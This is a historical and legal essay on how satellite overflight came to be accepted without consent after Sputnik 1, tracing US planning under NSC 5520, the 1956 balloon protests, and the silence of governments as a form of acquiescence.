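# Sputnik, the absence of protest, and the freedom to orbit over other countries

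## What did the law say about flying over another country before 1957?

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. It passed over foreign countries from its first day. The Soviet government had not asked those countries for permission, and none publicly objected. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 opened outer space to use by all states and barred them from claiming any part of it as territory. Governments now accept that a satellite may pass above any country without that country's consent. This rule is the freedom of orbital overflight, which American planners in the 1950s called "freedom of space".

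Orbiting over other countries became lawful although no one had approved it. How that happened, and how much governments' silence contributed, is a question about custom and consent between states. It also matters for artificial intelligence, because governments tolerate many uses that they have neither authorised nor forbidden and may later want to forbid. In 1957 the only law available was the law of aircraft.

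### The rule for aircraft

Airspace sovereignty is a state's exclusive legal authority over the air above its territory. Before the First World War, lawyers disagreed about whether states had this authority. The French jurist Paul Fauchille wanted the air to be free, while the English jurist John Westlake argued that it belonged to the state below. When war broke out, the belligerents asserted full control of their skies and neutral states refused passage to everyone. The Paris Convention of 1919, the first major treaty on flying, recognized in its first article that every power has "complete and exclusive sovereignty over the air space above its ...". Jacobini (1953), in *Problems of High Altitude or Space Jurisdiction*, attributed this outcome to national security.

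The parties softened this at once by promising each other's civil aircraft innocent passage in peacetime, though military aircraft still needed special authorisation. The *Chicago Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), which replaced the Paris treaty, has almost the same Article 1. The convention lets a private aircraft on a non-scheduled flight cross a foreign country without asking first, but the aircraft must land if told to. Scheduled airlines need permission, as do military, customs and police aircraft. States may close areas to foreign aircraft and ban cameras over their territory. Article 8, which looked like the most awkward provision for anyone planning a satellite, bars pilotless aircraft from flying over a foreign state without "special authorization by that State".

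Neither treaty defines "airspace", as Hogan pointed out in *Legal Terminology for the Upper Regions of the Atmosphere* (1957), and neither sets an upper limit. The United Nations Secretariat later explained in *The Question of the Definition and/or the Delimitation of Outer Space* (1970) that nobody had a practical need for a limit when the rule took shape. Lyon, in *Space Vehicles, Satellites, and the Law*, left open whether the drafters were prudently vague or lacked technical foresight. National laws gave little help. Nicaragua's constitution of 1950 claimed the "stratosphere", and Brazilian law referred only to "space". Peru, by contrast, declared flight free above 3,000 metres in 1921, but it later joined the Chicago system.

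The Soviet Union was not a party to the Chicago treaty, so customary international law governed overflight between it and other countries. Customary law is unwritten and arises from a general practice that states accept as law. It can bind a state that never signed a treaty on the subject, and a treaty may only write down an existing custom. In *The Legal Status of Outer Space and Relevant Issues*, Cheng (1983) described airspace sovereignty as a rule of general law that the two conventions confirmed. In *The Treatment of Aerial Intruders in Recent Practice and International Law*, Lissitzyn called the rule "very firmly established" since the First World War.

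A practice becomes customary law only if states believe that the law permits or requires it. Lawyers call this belief opinio juris. Governments have long sent condolences when a foreign head of state dies, for example, but the habit has never become law because none of them thinks it has a legal duty to do so.

In *Legal Problems Created by the Sputnik*, a lecture he gave in Montreal a month after the launch, Pépin concluded from the Soviet absence that other states had to respect Soviet airspace. He thought the Soviet Union had never recognised the rule in return, even though its own Air Code claimed complete and exclusive sovereignty over Soviet airspace. This reasoning seems weak, because a government that relies on a general rule against others has largely accepted it. His better argument was that the rule did not extend as high as a satellite.

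### Why an orbit cannot avoid foreign territory

A pilot can fly around a country that refuses entry, but a satellite operator cannot. Once the rocket engine stops, the satellite falls freely around the Earth in a plane that passes through the Earth's centre, and half of every revolution is on the far side of the planet. The angle between that plane and the equator, called the inclination, determines how far north and south the satellite travels. Even an orbit with zero inclination, directly above the equator, crosses South America, Africa and Indonesia. A satellite at a great enough height can match the Earth's rotation and stay above one point on the equator, but no rocket in 1957 could put one there.

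The official Soviet statement, Pravda's *Announcement of the First Satellite* (1957), gave Sputnik 1 a period of 1 hour 35 minutes, an inclination of 65 degrees and a maximum height of 900 km. The spaceflight history site RussianSpaceWeb has more exact figures: an orbit between 228 and 947 km above the surface, an inclination of 65.1 degrees and a period of 96.2 minutes. The heights and the period can be checked against each other, because the size of an orbit determines how long one revolution takes:

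T = 2π √(a³/μ)

Here a is the average of the orbit's greatest and least distances from the Earth's centre, and μ, a constant for the Earth's gravity, is 398,600 km³/s². The Earth's mean radius is 6,371 km and the average of the two heights is about 587 km, so a is about 6,958 km. That gives a period of 5,777 seconds, or 96.3 minutes, which agrees well with the published figure.

While the satellite goes round once, the Earth turns beneath it. A full turn takes 1,436 minutes, so in 96.2 minutes the Earth turns through

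360° × 96.2 / 1,436 = 24.1°

At the equator, where the circumference is 40,075 km, this comes to roughly 2,700 km, so each northbound pass crosses that far west of the one before. After fifteen revolutions, which take almost exactly a day, the tracks have gone right round the globe. The next track falls a few degrees from the first, so the gaps fill in over the following days.

The band between 65 degrees north and 65 degrees south covers about nine-tenths of the Earth's surface and includes at least part of every sovereign state's territory. In a pre-launch report held in the Wilson Center digital archive, Soviet officials warned that fragments might come down anywhere in this band, though they judged that a person was no more likely to be hit by one than by a meteorite or a falling aircraft. If the law had required consent from each country crossed, a satellite operator would have needed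 the agreement of practically every government, and any one of them could have refused.

### How high did sovereignty go?

Before Sputnik, lawyers were debating how high a state's territory extended. Delbert Terrill, in a history for Air University (1999), credits the debate largely to a 1951 article by John Cobb Cooper, an American law professor at McGill University who had served in the United States delegation at Chicago. Cooper insisted that a state's territory must have an upper boundary. His colleagues disagreed about where it lay, and some denied that there was one.

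Westlake wrote in 1906 that the right of the state below "remains the same whatever the distance". This view drew on an old maxim of property law that whoever owns the soil owns everything above it up to the heavens. Jacobini observed that the maxim and airspace sovereignty do not fit together very well, since the heavens have no end, while the air, by the figure he cited, becomes negligible at about 120 miles. But modern writers still defended the position, including Peng Ming-Min, one of Cooper's first graduates at McGill, who argued in 1952 that the whole law of air navigation applied to every type of flight at any height. On that reading, a satellite would have come under Article 8, and a state that launched one without authorisation from the countries below would have broken the treaty.

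A variant set a limit so remote that it hardly mattered. On this view, a state may protect itself against falling objects, so its sovereignty should reach as far as objects can fall on it. On this basis, a writer named Kroell placed the frontier at about forty Earth radii in 1953, roughly two-thirds of the way to the Moon.

It is doubtful that the Soviet jurists A. Kislov and S. Krylov believed in unlimited sovereignty, though Western writers often said they did, citing an article the two published in March 1956. Crane (1962), in *Soviet Attitude Toward International Space Law*, reported that leading American commentators had read the article as extending Soviet sovereignty into outer space without limit, while other readers thought it concerned only the airspace. Crane found only one Soviet statement that clearly allowed sovereignty beyond the airspace. It appeared after Sputnik and was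 based on security rather than the old maxim. Soviet lawyers do not seem to have had a common position before the launch. V. I. Lisovsky's 1955 textbook extended the airspace through the stratosphere to about 75 km, well below Sputnik's orbit.

In 1956 the British international lawyer Wilfred Jenks used astronomy to make the most damaging objection to unlimited sovereignty. Lines drawn upward from a country's borders spread apart and form a kind of cone. Because the Earth spins and travels around the Sun, that cone sweeps continuously through space, and planets and stars pass in and out of it. Hogan records that Jenks called the result "a meaningless and dangerous abstraction". The objection works against any claim to fixed regions of space, but it is less decisive against a claim to exclude objects that pass a few hundred kilometres overhead, where the cone is still not much wider than the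 country.

Jenks's point pushed many lawyers towards a boundary at the top of the air, or at least of the air that can hold up an aircraft. Oscar Schachter argued in 1956 that such a limit would stay within the meaning of "airspace" in the aviation treaties. The physics behind it is simple. In level flight two things balance a craft's weight: the lift it gets from the air, and the centrifugal effect of moving fast around a curved Earth. In symbols,

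mg = L + mv²/r

where m is the craft's mass, g the acceleration of gravity, L the lift, v the speed and r the distance from the Earth's centre. Lyon gives the example of the American Bell X-2 rocket plane, which reached 126,000 feet in 1956 with lift supplying 98 per cent of the support. At around 275,000 feet (84 km) the air is too thin to supply any, and a craft stays up only if it moves at orbital speed. Sputnik 1 never came below 228 km, so on this theory it was outside national territory for the whole of every revolution.

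Cooper expanded the same idea in 1956. He proposed a new treaty that would give states full sovereignty up to the height where aircraft can operate, about thirty miles. Above that, a "contiguous" zone would reach to 300 miles, still under sovereignty but with a right of transit for non-military craft on their way up or down. Space beyond that zone would be free. In a letter to *The Times* of 2 September 1957, he raised the top of the contiguous zone to 600 miles, or 966 km. Sputnik went up a month later, and its highest point was 947 km. If states had adopted Cooper's last proposal, the entire orbit would have been under national sovereignty, and the right of transit for craft going up or down would not clearly have covered a satellite that circled there for weeks.

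Any boundary based on the definition of an aircraft also had a legal problem. The Dutch jurist D. Goedhuis argued in 1958 that the definition was a technical matter for the treaty annexes, whereas sovereignty was a general principle independent of the treaties. He found nothing in the negotiating records to suggest that states had meant to give up the space above where aircraft could fly.

Some lawyers argued instead that a state owned as much of the space above it as it could control, just as states had once claimed the sea as far as their coastal guns could fire. The Soviet legal encyclopedia came close to this in its 1953 and 1956 editions, which stated that no ceiling had been fixed but that the technical capabilities of aviation determined it in practice. Tang considers the theory too simple. The boundary would rise with every improvement in rockets and would be higher over a strong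 state than over a weak one. In September 1957 Shawcross, co-author of a leading British treatise on air law, suspected that Cooper's zones rested on the same analogy with coastal guns. He replied in *The Times* that the gunnery rule was long obsolete and had never really applied to the air, and that no state could detect a rocket at such distances, let alone intercept it. If control was the test, every orbit was free in 1957 and would remain so until somebody built a weapon that could reach it.

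Shawcross preferred to treat the space beyond the atmosphere as something no state can own, a view close to that of Jenks and to one strand of Cooper's thinking. Both men regarded the high seas as the nearest comparison. A ship on the high seas answers to the state whose flag it flies and needs no one else's permission to be there, and a satellite would have the same freedom. The idea predated rockets that could test it. The Brussels lawyer Emile Laude had predicted a separate "law of space" in 1910, and a Soviet writer, V. A. Zarzar, had spoken of free movement at great heights in 1927. But the freedom of the seas rested on centuries of navigation, and no one had yet navigated space. The comparison also didn't help establish where a state's airspace ended and free space began.

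### Protest and silence

None of these theories was law, because lawyers can only propose rules. Customary law comes from what governments do and what they accept from one another, so much depended on how they would react to the first satellite.

A government that objects to another state's conduct can protest by formally stating that it regards the conduct as unlawful or does not accept its legal effect. A protest preserves the objecting state's rights and makes it harder for anyone to claim later that the practice was generally accepted. The Soviet government made such a protest the year before Sputnik, after the United States sent 516 camera-carrying balloons towards Soviet territory. Deputy Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko wrote to the American ambassador on 5 February 1956. According to CAFE's *The Ownership of the Upper Air*, he described the flights as "a gross violation of Soviet airspace"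 and demanded that they stop immediately.

A government's silence can count as consent if the circumstances called for a reaction. This is called acquiescence. Silence alone is not enough, because the government may not have known about the conduct or may have had no reason to respond. The exact test is somewhat difficult to define.

At least one American lawyer relied on acquiescence before any satellite had flown. In July 1955 the White House announced a satellite for the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme that would run from July 1957 to December 1958. Some American lawyers worried that Moscow would protest. Andrew Haley, general counsel of the American Rocket Society, answered that the United States might treat the project as having tacit consent because no state had objected, including the Soviet Union and the other states on the programme's organising committee.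 Pépin applied the same reasoning to Sputnik in November 1957, since the Soviet Union had repeatedly announced that it intended to launch and no one had protested. Both men inferred a good deal from silence about a plan. Governments had heard that a scientific satellite was coming, but no one had asked them to agree that any satellite, for any purpose, could cross their territory permanently.

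## Why did the United States want a first satellite that nobody would protest?

President Eisenhower's advisers wanted eventually to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. They expected this to be easier to defend if a small scientific satellite had already passed over other countries without any government objecting. The White House did not mention this purpose when it announced the satellite in July 1955.

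### From RAND to the Technological Capabilities Panel

Military interest in satellites was almost ten years old by then. In March 1946 the Army Air Forces asked RAND, their new research group in California, for an engineering study. Hall's *Origins of U.S. Space Policy* recounts that RAND's engineers ruled out the satellite as a weapons carrier but thought it could observe the weather, relay messages and carry out reconnaissance. Civilian scientists who reviewed the idea for the military in 1948 accepted that a satellite was feasible but doubted that it was worth the money. RAND continued its research, and by the early 1950s its researchers agreed that the best use was observing the ground. Their final report, Project Feed Back, appeared on 1 March 1954. It described a television satellite in a near-polar orbit that would return about 30 million pictures a year, as many as the Air Force's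 photographic archive had acquired in the previous twenty-five years.

Such a satellite would have to cross the Soviet Union. An Air Force study group known as Beacon Hill noted this in a 1952 report and warned that any intrusion over Soviet territory needed approval "at the highest level".

Eisenhower worried constantly about a surprise nuclear attack, and his intelligence agencies could tell him little about Soviet forces. On 27 March 1954 he put the problem to a group of scientists, who formed what became the Technological Capabilities Panel, chaired by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel's report of 14 February 1955 is best known for speeding up American missile programmes. In its intelligence section, a group under Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid, recommended an immediate start on a small scientific satellite. It would fly above national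 airspace and establish "freedom of space" in international law for the military satellites to follow. Hall reports, however, that Killian regarded RAND's military observation satellite as a "peripheral project" and refused to support it until after Sputnik.

Scientists meanwhile wanted a satellite for their own reasons. According to the Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the International Geophysical Year (IGY), the programme began in 1950 as a proposal for a third "Polar Year". The Soviet Union did not belong to the scientific council that sponsored the IGY, but joined the programme through the council's subsidiary bodies. In October 1954 the council called for satellite launches during the IGY, and in March 1955 the American national committee (USNC) asked its government for one. The USNC's minutes show that its members called the satellite the "Long Playing Rocket". On 18 May their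 chairman told them to keep the matter confidential until the government had decided on "high policy".

### The directive of May 1955

Donald Quarles, the assistant secretary of defense for research and development, drafted that policy as paper NSC 5520 for the National Security Council, the president's committee of senior officials on defence and foreign affairs. The council endorsed it on 26 May 1955, and Eisenhower approved it the next day. The space historian Dwayne Day, in The Space Review's *Tinker, tailor, satellite, spy* (2007), puts the approval in March, but the draft is dated 20 May.

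A copy of the directive survives behind the National Security Council's *Implications of the Soviet Earth Satellite for U.S. Security* (1957), a memorandum from the week after Sputnik. Quarles proposed a satellite of five to ten pounds, to fly in 1957 or 1958 at a cost of about $20 million. He listed the scientific benefits first, then wrote that the first nation to launch would gain considerable prestige and that a Soviet success might weaken other countries' resolve to resist communist threats. He next gave the legal purpose, which was to provide "a test of the principle of 'Freedom of Space'", although preliminary studies had found no legal obstacle to launching the satellite.

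The directive favoured launching under international auspices such as the IGY to emphasise peaceful purposes. One condition was that the arrangements must not involve "actions which imply a requirement for prior consent by any nation" under the orbit. This was probably because a government that asks for permission admits that it needs it, and a single refusal would have turned an unsettled question into an open dispute. If the United States launched without asking, other governments would have to decide whether to object. They would have little reason to, since the satellite was roughly the size of a basketball, its orbit would be public and its scientific results would be free to everyone. If they let it pass, American officials could later describe the flight as a practice that states had accepted. A reconnaissance satellite would use the same region of space, so a government that protested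 against it would have to explain what had changed.

This plan had a gap, because a government could object that the satellites' purpose had changed. The law did not require a state that tolerated measurements of the upper atmosphere to tolerate photographs of its airfields. The drafters did address the fear of attack, pointing out that a bomb released from a satellite would continue alongside it in orbit. But that argument did not cover the satellites the planners had in mind, which would carry cameras rather than weapons.

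The policy ruled out any step that implied the countries under the orbit had a say, but the engineers still expected some negotiation with them. The technical annex to the directive compared an orbit along the equator with an inclined orbit from Florida, which would pass over nearly everything between 35 degrees north and 35 degrees south. It favored the inclined orbit on most counts, partly because that orbit needed no tropical launching expedition, but warned that it might substantially increase the diplomatic negotiations required.

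Nelson Rockefeller, a special assistant to the president, wrote a letter in support. He thought the launch raised "basically new questions" of jurisdiction and would frighten people, and he wanted sponsors who were as hard to criticise as possible. He also noted that the Soviet Union was represented in the IGY, whose organisers had endorsed a satellite. If communist governments tried to portray the project as a threat, the United States could cite this in reply. This argument resembles Haley's public one about tacit consent, but Rockefeller was preparing it before anyone outside the government knew of the plan.

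On 27 July Eisenhower met Quarles and other officials to settle the wording of the announcement. They agreed to stress the benefit to science throughout the world and to avoid any link with missiles. The president's press secretary briefed reporters on 28 July. The formal text, *Statement by James C. Hagerty* (Hagerty, 1955), is dated 29 July and presents the satellite as the American contribution to the IGY. The first Soviet response to the plan came on 2 August, when the academician Leonid Sedov told a press conference in Copenhagen that his country planned satellites too. According to notes in a document collection from the University of Maryland (2008), this was the first time a Soviet official had spoken of launching satellites during the IGY.

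### The choice of Vanguard

That same month a committee under Homer Stewart, an engineer at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, chose the launcher. The Army's team, which included Wernher von Braun, had offered to launch a small inert satellite on one of its missiles. The Naval Research Laboratory offered Vanguard, whose rocket combined two types built for upper-air research. The Air Force proposed a version of its Atlas missile but had little enthusiasm for the project, because it conflicted with the Air Force's own military satellite.

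The committee chose the Navy's Vanguard, and people have argued about the decision ever since because the Army's rocket seemed closer to ready. A research rocket suited a policy of looking peaceful, but it is less clear whether that decided the matter. According to The Space Review, the historian Michael Neufeld found that the Navy's entry scored well on the satellite itself and on tracking, that one member's vote decided the result, and that nobody knows why he voted as he did. Neufeld found no clear evidence of prejudice against the Army or its German engineers. Von Braun later lobbied to have the decision reversed, but the Defense Department refused.

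### Asking permission: Open Skies

The planners treated aircraft differently from satellites. On 21 July 1955, a week before the satellite announcement, Eisenhower proposed to Soviet leaders at a summit in Geneva that each country give the other facilities for aerial photography and let it fly supervised reconnaissance missions over its territory. Newspapers later named the proposal Open Skies. He told reporters, in remarks collected by The American Presidency Project, that he would keep prohibited areas to a minimum, because only then could each side be convinced that the other was not preparing an attack.

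Premier Nikolai Bulganin and the Communist Party leader Nikita Khrushchev privately rejected the idea that same day as an attempt to "accumulate target information". Foreign Minister Molotov softened this position slightly in November, when he was willing to consider aerial photography "at the concluding stage" of arms reductions, according to a disarmament record in the ICAAD archive. Eisenhower later said he had known the Soviets would not accept the idea.

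The offer still has legal significance. Eisenhower asked for Soviet agreement to flights by aircraft, as the ordinary rule of airspace sovereignty required. Eight days later, his government announced a satellite that would cross foreign territory, without asking any country for permission. The two announcements are consistent only if an orbit lies outside national airspace, which American officials hoped to establish. Despite the Soviet refusal, Eisenhower approved flights over the Soviet Union by the U-2 spy plane the following year.

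### The balloons of 1956

Project Genetrix showed what happened when the United States flew cameras over Soviet territory without permission and the Soviets could prove it. RAND had conceived the project, and the Department of State's *Editorial Note* on its origins records that the Air Force launched more than 500 test balloons before giving the Strategic Air Command the job in March 1955. A secret Department of State message to 41 diplomatic missions, which were to have a cover story ready, described a plan for about 2,700 balloons, 2,500 with cameras and 200 with equipment to intercept electronic signals. The balloons would drift east across communist territory for several days at 40,000 to 80,000 feet, and aircraft would collect the payloads over the western Pacific.

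According to CAFE, the cover story was weather research for the coming IGY, the same programme that was to give the satellite its scientific standing. Launches from Turkey, West Germany, Norway and other allied countries began on 10 January 1956 and went on for four weeks. By Hall's count, 67 of the 516 balloons reached the recovery area, and crews retrieved 44 payloads, about one for every twelve balloons launched. Soviet forces shot down many of the others.

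Besides Gromyko's note, the Soviet Union sent protests to the countries that had hosted the launches. China, then a Soviet ally, accused the United States of "provocative acts" over Chinese territory. Soviet officials laid out more than fifty deflated balloons at a Moscow palace for foreign reporters, and Gromyko offered to exhibit them in New York, London or Paris. He noted that none of the captured balloons carried instruments for measuring pressure, temperature or humidity.

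John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, faced twenty questions about the balloons at his press conference on 7 February and replied that "the question of the ownership of the upper air is a disputable question". He added that winds were hard to predict and that it would be "quite accidental" if a camera recorded anything significant on the ground. Learning on Screen's *Soviet Protests U.S. Balloons Endanger Aircraft*, a newsreel commentary from that month, accepted that every country has a right to the air above it when it comes to aeroplanes, but said that balloons complicated the issue because they can blow anywhere.

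Dulles's answer was legally weak. At 80,000 feet, or about 24 km, the balloons were well below the limits that Cooper and Lisovsky had suggested. An American paper later released by the NRO, the agency responsible for spy satellites, reports that the Soviets claimed sovereignty to an unlimited height in their case against the balloons. A claim to a lower height would have been enough. Hall judges that the flights "clearly violated Soviet national sovereignty". The State Department came close to conceding the principle on 1 March, when it accused the Soviet Union of sending balloons over Alaska and complained that Moscow wanted "one rule for itself and another for the rest of the world".

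Eisenhower ordered a halt to the balloon flights, which Hall dates to 6 February. *Giebelstadt, West Germany*, an account of the balloon programme, quotes his conclusion that the flights gave "more legitimate grounds for irritation" than their results could make up for. The State Department told Moscow that, to avoid misunderstandings, it would try to avoid further launches that might cross Soviet territory. It did not apologise or admit to breaking the law. When the Air Force chief of staff proposed another balloon project in March, Eisenhower's staff secretary told him that the president was "not interested in any more balloons". The Air Force later sent up a few that flew higher, and Eisenhower stopped those as well.

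The episode gave the planners good reason to want an openly scientific first satellite. The balloons flew lower than any satellite, had a hidden purpose, and came down on Soviet soil, where officials could photograph them. The episode doesn't show which of these differences mattered most, but a satellite with a camera would share only the hidden purpose. The cover story had also done some harm, because the Soviets had caught the United States using the IGY to disguise reconnaissance.

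### Keeping the question off the agenda

Through 1956 and most of 1957, American officials tried to prevent an international debate about space law before anyone had launched a satellite. Administration leaders restrained officials from discussing spaceflight in public. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile and space work, announced in a February 1957 speech that his service was ready to move rapidly into space. The Pentagon told him the next day not to use the word "space" in future speeches, and he was still angry about it in 1985.

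Quarles, by then secretary of the Air Force, went further in November 1956. He ordered the service to stop all work towards building its military satellite and forbade even a mock-up without his personal permission. The Air Force learned that no military satellite would go into orbit before a scientific one. He later released $10 million for components only, and the ban on building complete systems lasted until September 1957. Money for satellites was also generally short, but that would hardly explain a ban on mock-ups.

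The same caution shaped American policy at the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which administers the Chicago Convention and was an obvious place to negotiate an upper limit to airspace. Terrill (1999) describes how the Air Force persuaded the interagency committee that set American positions there to oppose any convention on outer space. The United States then resisted several attempts to draft one, and ICAO generally went along. The Air Force wanted the law to develop from practice and technology rather than from rules jurists wrote in advance. Negotiations could have put the boundary in the wrong place, and they would have invited every member state to take a position on satellites overhead.

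This was only partly a coordinated strategy. Terrill finds that the administration never properly explained to the uniformed services that its aim was free passage, and they sometimes worked against that aim. At ICAO, the Air Force's distrust of treaties happened to serve the president's purpose.

### What historians dispute

In 2007 Day argued that Richard Bissell of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was the first to think of a precedent-setting satellite, an idea historians had for years traced to the Technological Capabilities Panel. The evidence is a set of memos from September 1954, which The Space Review quotes at length. In one, drafted for the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, to send to Eisenhower, Bissell proposed launching the first satellite "in a peaceful setting", which would "set an international precedent" and make later launches easier. Dulles apparently never sent the memo.

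Day soon corrected himself in *Bissell's people*, published in The Space Review, where he reported that an unidentified young Air Force officer on Bissell's staff had written the first memo. Day still suspects that Bissell passed the idea to Killian's panel, but he has no document to prove it. The American physicist Lloyd Berkner was promoting an IGY satellite in Europe at the same time, which Day thinks was a coincidence. The memos are the earliest known statement of the plan, but an earlier one is possible, since RAND had held a conference on the political and psychological effects of satellites in 1949 and the Beacon Hill group had seen the overflight problem in 1952.

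Walter McDougall and Stephen Ambrose proposed in the 1980s that the satellite's real purpose was to set a legal precedent for overflight, rather than to serve science or prestige. They were working from a copy of NSC 5520 with passages blacked out. A full text released in 1996 supported them, because the blacked-out passages included the words "intelligence applications warrant an immediate program". Hall calls the scientific satellite a "stalking horse" for the military one.

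The record of a later meeting fits this explanation less well. On 10 May 1957 the National Security Council (1957) discussed whether to continue the satellite project, whose estimated cost had risen from at most $20 million to $110 million. Eisenhower complained about expensive instruments and said that the prestige depended on getting a satellite into orbit. Allen Dulles warned that the Soviets would make propaganda out of an American withdrawal. The State Department's representative also spoke of prestige, and the president of the National Academy of Sciences spoke mainly of the scientific value. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, denied that the project was vital to national security. Parts of the record are deleted, but nobody mentions overflight in the rest. Secrecy may be part of the reason, since civilian scientists were in the room. Even so, the wish for a precedent seems to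 explain why the United States launched its satellite under IGY sponsorship and without requesting consent better than it explains why the government kept paying for it.

Terrill also argues that the administration did not care about being first as long as everyone accepted free passage. Quarles's remark after Sputnik that the Soviets had done the United States a good turn is often read this way. But in earlier documents, Bissell wanted the government to do "everything possible" to gain the prestige of being first, and Rockefeller called the project a race that the country could not afford to lose. Still, NSC 5520 barred the satellite from materially delaying other major defence programmes. In July 1957 Allen Dulles advised Quarles that the Soviet Union would try to launch first and could probably do so that year, but the programme did not speed up. American leaders wanted to win but would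 not sacrifice much to make sure of it, and Hall thinks they badly underestimated the shock of losing.

In June 1957 a working group under the council drafted a statement for use if the Soviets announced or launched a satellite. The group assigned the statement to the president of the National Academy of Sciences so that a scientist would give the American response.

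## What did governments say, and not say, when Sputnik flew over them?

According to Allen Dulles, the Soviet Union announced Sputnik 1 about two hours after it reached orbit. By then the satellite had already circled the Earth once, so no government could have objected before it crossed foreign territory. In the following weeks, governments said a great deal about Soviet rockets, American prestige and disarmament, but hardly anything about whether the satellite was allowed to fly over other countries.

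### Washington's first week

On 8 October Quarles, now deputy secretary of defense, discussed the launch with Eisenhower and remarked that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", by establishing "the concept of freedom of international space". Eisenhower then asked about a reconnaissance satellite. American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air*, an online history, quotes the exchange, with several cuts, from McDougall's 1985 book.

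Quarles made the same point two days later at a meeting of the National Security Council (1957), whose minutes give it in more detail. He told the council that one aim of the American satellite programme had been to establish the freedom of outer space, meaning that space was international rather than national. He said the Soviets had been "very helpful" in this, because their satellite had crossed practically every country and "there have thus far been no protests". He thought the launch was very significant for reconnaissance satellites.

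The council spent most of its time on missiles, propaganda and how to answer Congress. Eisenhower also asked about a newspaper story in which two intelligence officials claimed that Sputnik was photographing the United States. Quarles thought the story was groundless but admitted that nobody could be certain, and Dulles did not yet know whether the satellite was sending coded messages. Despite this uncertainty, the minutes record no suggestion that the United States should object.

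Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, began his public response on 9 October by separating the satellite from the Soviet missile, which he considered only indirectly related. He told reporters that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air" and that it posed no additional threat. Calling the satellite harmless left his government in a poor position to protest about it. On 10 October the American ambassador to the United Nations, Henry Cabot Lodge, compared space to atomic energy and urged other governments not to miss the chance to reserve space for peaceful use. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, treats his speech as part of a longer American effort to bring space under arms control.

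### Reactions in other capitals

Christian Herter, the acting secretary of state, gave the council a first survey of foreign opinion, with quotations from Turkey, Morocco and the Philippines. He called the early reactions "pretty somber". Allied governments had stayed fairly firm but wanted reassurance that the Soviet Union had not overtaken the United States. Neutral governments were congratulating themselves on their neutrality. China declared that the satellite proved Soviet military and scientific supremacy. It did not protest against the satellite's overflight, although it had protested against the American balloons in 1956.

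According to Hansard (1957), the record of debates, British members of parliament also asked on 29 October why Britain had fallen behind the Soviet Union and which British scientists had observed the satellite. In December a member named Moss came closer to the legal question. He asked whether the government would propose placing everything more than three miles above the Earth under United Nations jurisdiction, as far as missiles and similar devices were concerned. The minister, David Ormsby-Gore, referred him to Western proposals for inspecting objects sent through space (Hansard, 1957).

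The closest thing to a legal objection came later, from a member of parliament rather than a government. On 1 June 1960, a month after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2, a minister answered a question about shooting down or interfering with a Soviet satellite launched on 15 May. According to Hansard (1960), he said that the satellite and its rocket had passed over the United Kingdom thirty-five times and that the government had taken no such steps. Sir Richard Glyn then argued that the Chicago Convention gave every nation absolute sovereignty over its airspace, against both piloted and unpiloted machines. The minister had already left questions about the law of airspace to the Foreign Secretary.

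### How good is the evidence that nobody protested?

Quarles's remark about protests covers only the first six days. When Pépin said in November 1957 that no one had protested, he was referring to the Soviet announcements before the launch. Loftus Becker, the State Department's legal adviser, was also referring to announcements when he told senators in May 1958 that no nation had protested. American Spacecraft states that the flight itself aroused no diplomatic protests but gives no separate source. None of these statements is based on a search of foreign ministries' archives, and a government could have complained to Moscow privately without Washington knowing.

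It seems safe to accept that no government protested publicly in the first months after Sputnik's launch. A public protest would be much harder to overlook than a private one, and one from another country would have helped Becker's case that the United States could still object to satellites. Governments may have complained privately, which would matter because a protest does not have to be public to preserve a state's rights.

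### When American satellites followed

The United States launched Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958 and Vanguard 1 on 17 March. No Soviet protest against either has come to light, but this does not show that the Soviet government accepted overflight, because neither satellite passed over Soviet territory. Both flew at inclinations of about 33 or 34 degrees, which kept them south of the southernmost point of the Soviet Union, just north of 35 degrees latitude. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* also describes the first American satellite as one whose orbit would not cross the Soviet Union.

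Explorer 4, launched in July 1958 at an inclination of about 50 degrees, crossed the Caucasus and Soviet Central Asia. No Soviet protest against it is known. By then three Soviet satellites had crossed the United States, so the Americans could have answered any complaint by pointing to those flights.

At the United Nations, the Soviet government proposed a ban on military uses of "cosmic space", the removal of foreign military bases and an international agency to supervise a programme of space research. When the proposal was discussed in the British parliament, the minister John Profumo called the demand about bases quite unacceptable (Hansard, 1959). A member of parliament said in the same exchange that one part of the proposal would have allowed rocket launches into space only under an agreed international programme. Launching would then have depended on other states' agreement, so the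 Soviet government was not yet defending an unconditional freedom to orbit.

American policy had a similar condition. In November 1956 the United States decided to seek an arms-control system that would eventually prohibit the production of military space vehicles, and in January 1957 it proposed that states test space vehicles under international auspices and inspection. Both governments publicly linked the use of space to peaceful purposes while preparing military uses.

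### Becker's testimony of May 1958

American officials did not behave as though Sputnik had settled the law. Becker testified to the Senate's special committee on space on 14 May 1958, by which time two Soviet and three American satellites had reached orbit. Colonel Ned Hand of the US Air Force quoted him at length in a 1966 paper on the United Nations and space law.

Becker wanted to correct the idea that the IGY had left the United States with no right to protest against satellites or take action against them. He pointed out that scientific bodies acting in a private capacity, not governments, had made the IGY arrangements. Some governments, including the American and Soviet ones, had then announced that they would launch satellites for scientific investigation, and no nation had protested. From this he inferred an "implied agreement" that states could put scientific satellites into orbit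 during the IGY. After that, their rights would depend on whatever agreement they could reach.

Haley and Pépin had drawn a broader conclusion from the same silence. Becker accepted that silence could amount to consent, but he thought this consent never covered reconnaissance satellites and covered scientific satellites only through December 1958.

Becker said that the United States "has not recognized any top or upper limit to its sovereignty". The State Department had never officially adopted a definition of airspace to fill the gap in the Chicago Convention. One suggestion was that airspace included every region with any atmosphere, and Becker understood that the atmosphere extended 10,000 miles (about 16,000 km) above the surface. It would therefore be "perfectly rational", he said, for the United States to claim sovereignty up to that height, which would include every satellite launched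 by then. The greatest height of Sputnik 1 was about one-seventeenth of that.

He described a claim that the United States could make, but did not make it. When senators questioned him, he mentioned a scientist who had found signs of atmosphere at 40,000 or even 200,000 miles, but thought 10,000 could serve as "an outside limit". *The American Position on Outer Space and Antarctica* (1959), a comment in the American Journal of International Law, collects these answers. It also records that he told a House committee he did not want to hurry to restrict American sovereignty, because a decision about where it ended would be "a permanent decision".

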